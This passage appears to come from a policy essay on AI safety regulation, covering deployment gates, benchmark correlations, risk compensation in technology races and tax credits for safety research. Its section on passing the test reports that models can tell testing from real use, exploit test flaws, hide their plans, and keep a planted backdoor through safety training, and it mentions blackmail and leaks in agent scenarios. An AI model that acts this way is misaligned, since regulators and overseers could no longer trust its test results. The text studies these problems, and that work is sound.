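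Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models that act as agents and found that knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they added newer models, though this change could be due to chance. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests among 7 models disappeared among 18, which is a good reason to distrust small comparisons. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one company to another, so developers' choices may matter a good deal.

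Training can also change how capability relates to results on a safety test. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model flattered users more than the smaller one did, while in the next generation the larger model flattered them slightly less. A regulator that chose a test because capability did not help with it would therefore have to keep checking that this was still true.

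Canale asked how much more work a larger model needs to reach the same level of safety. He assumed that the effort grows as N^α, where N is the model's size, so an α above 1 means the effort grows faster than the model. For text classifiers under attack, he estimated an α of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defensive training. For risky attitudes that models express when asked, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needs about three times as much effort. Correcting false answers took no more effort in larger models. He could not reach a firm result for sycophancy.

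In the spending model, K would then rise more slowly than the size of the AI model for some problems, and developers might still be able to pass a gate as models grow. But Canale's main tests used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, the exponents rose gradually towards 1 among the largest of them, and he makes no claim about frontier models.

### Research on passing the test

Volkswagen used software to cheat emissions tests on its diesel cars. According to the EPA, the software recognised the official laboratory test from steering, speed, air pressure and the time since the engine started. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

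Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to behave differently under test without its developer intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing experimental evidence that models can tell testing from real use, or exploit flaws in a test and learn to hide their plans to do so.

A gate could make this problem worse. If a developer retrains a model until it passes, the model may behave well in general or only when it detects a test, and the developer may be unable to tell which. In one experiment, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, in models of five sizes. A few hundred training examples removed the behaviour when he knew the trigger, but it survived in four of the five models when the safety training did not use the trigger.

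A model can do well on a badly scored test without any deception. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Regulators can respond as the West Virginia researchers did, by testing under conditions close to real use and continuing to test after release. For a catastrophic risk, though, evidence from real use may come too late.

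### When safer technology leads to more risk

A second objection applies even if the test is conducted honestly. If a developer is holding back a powerful system because it is too dangerous, research that makes the system somewhat safer may persuade the developer to release it, which would expose the public to a new risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) calls this risk compensation and analyses it in a race between two states. In each round, a state can wait, deploy a weaker but fairly well understood version of a technology, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version offers a better chance of victory but a higher risk of disaster. A state that waits may learn to use the technology safely, unless its rival wins first. The winner receives 0, the loser −e, and both receive −1 after a disaster. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity,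 or how much each side minds losing.

The next table applies the values from the paper's charts to two equally advanced states. Each attempt with the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 45% chance of winning. An attempt with the powerful version has a 95% chance of ending the race, in either victory or disaster. Between rounds, each state has a 25% chance of fully mastering the technology. The calculation assumes that the states settle on the safest choice that neither has a reason to abandon.

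| Disaster risk of the powerful version, per attempt | Overall risk, low enmity (e = 0.3) | Overall risk, high enmity (e = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9% | 26% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

In the low-enmity race, both states use the weaker version when the powerful one carries a 25% risk. Safety research that cuts this risk to 15% makes the powerful version worth the risk to them, and the overall danger nearly doubles. The research leaves everyone better off only if it cuts the risk to about 8%. In the high-enmity race, the states use the powerful version anyway, so any safety improvement reduces the overall danger.

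The effect therefore depends on conditions. Stafford and colleagues prove it for equally advanced rivals when the weaker version is fairly safe and moderately effective. It also appears in versions of their model with more than two states, and in those where a disaster harms only the state that caused it. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making the weaker version safer.

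The best reply is that in this model each state decides for itself how much risk to accept, whereas a gate can fix the risk allowed at release. Suppose a rule barred any version with more than a 5% chance of disaster. Cutting the powerful version's risk from 25% to 15% would then not allow its release, which would have to wait until research brought the risk down to 5%. Until then, the overall risk would stay at 9% in the low-enmity race and fall from 26% to 9% in the other.

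The reply works only if the gate limits the risk itself. A rule that requires a fixed list of safeguards lets the risk rise as models become more capable. Even a limit on risk applies to only one release at a time. If each release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, ten independent releases together carry about 18%, so a gate that allows faster progress may have to become stricter over time. Both rivals must also obey it, which is much easier to arrange for two companies in one country than for two hostile states.

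### Paying for safety directly

A government could instead reward safety research without blocking any release. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for developers' safety research and for customers who buy certified systems, priority in federal purchasing, and a presidential medal. Arbel, a law professor, argues that such rewards are easier to pass than mandates while American politicians worry about competition with China.

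His model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, and its credit changed how they spent additional money. He thinks AI developers need a similar incentive. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

Subsidizing safety research requires distinguishing it from capability research, a difficulty that a deployment gate avoids. Arbel acknowledges this problem and proposes audits. He also argues that developers already spend as much as they want on capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense. But a developer could claim the credit without an elaborate scheme, by describing work it was going to do anyway as safety research. Ren and colleagues write that academics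 already have a reason to present capability work this way when they apply for grants.

In the spending model, a credit that covers half the cost of research has the same effect as f = 0.5. Combined with a gate, it would make a $1,000m requirement worth attempting and would cost the government about $207m. Without a gate or some other reward for safety, a company receiving a 50% credit would fund only projects that return at least 50 cents on the dollar through a better product. A credit on its own therefore favours the research that overlaps most with capability, as critics say gates do.

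Unlike a gate, direct funding can support work on problems so hard that a developer facing a gate would give up, and it can go to universities that have no product to release. Arbel's credits for customers and priority in purchasing are closer to a gate because they reward certified results. They would also need reliable tests, although a developer that wrongly failed one would lose a discount or a contract instead of its whole market.

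*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and penalties in a model of a technology race. Teams either take safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down, or skip them and risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the prize is large and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the teams would be better off all taking precautions if the risk of disaster is above about 33%. Without rewards or penalties, however, they tend to skip precautions until the risk reaches about 78%.

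Incentives can help between those two figures. Teams that take precautions can slow a reckless rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to cooperate, or speed up a careful one by sharing staff and knowledge, but either action slows the team that takes it. A strong enough penalty makes safety the more successful strategy throughout this range, but penalties can also hold back useful development where the risk is low. Han and colleagues found that rewards avoid this drawback and can, in several scenarios, make development both safer and faster.

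The result gives only limited support for subsidies. The teams in the model already know how to be safe and only decide whether the precautions are worth taking, so the model leaves out the search for new ones. A disaster also harms only the team that caused it. If it harmed outsiders too, precautions would be worth taking at lower levels of risk, and fewer penalties would count as excessive.
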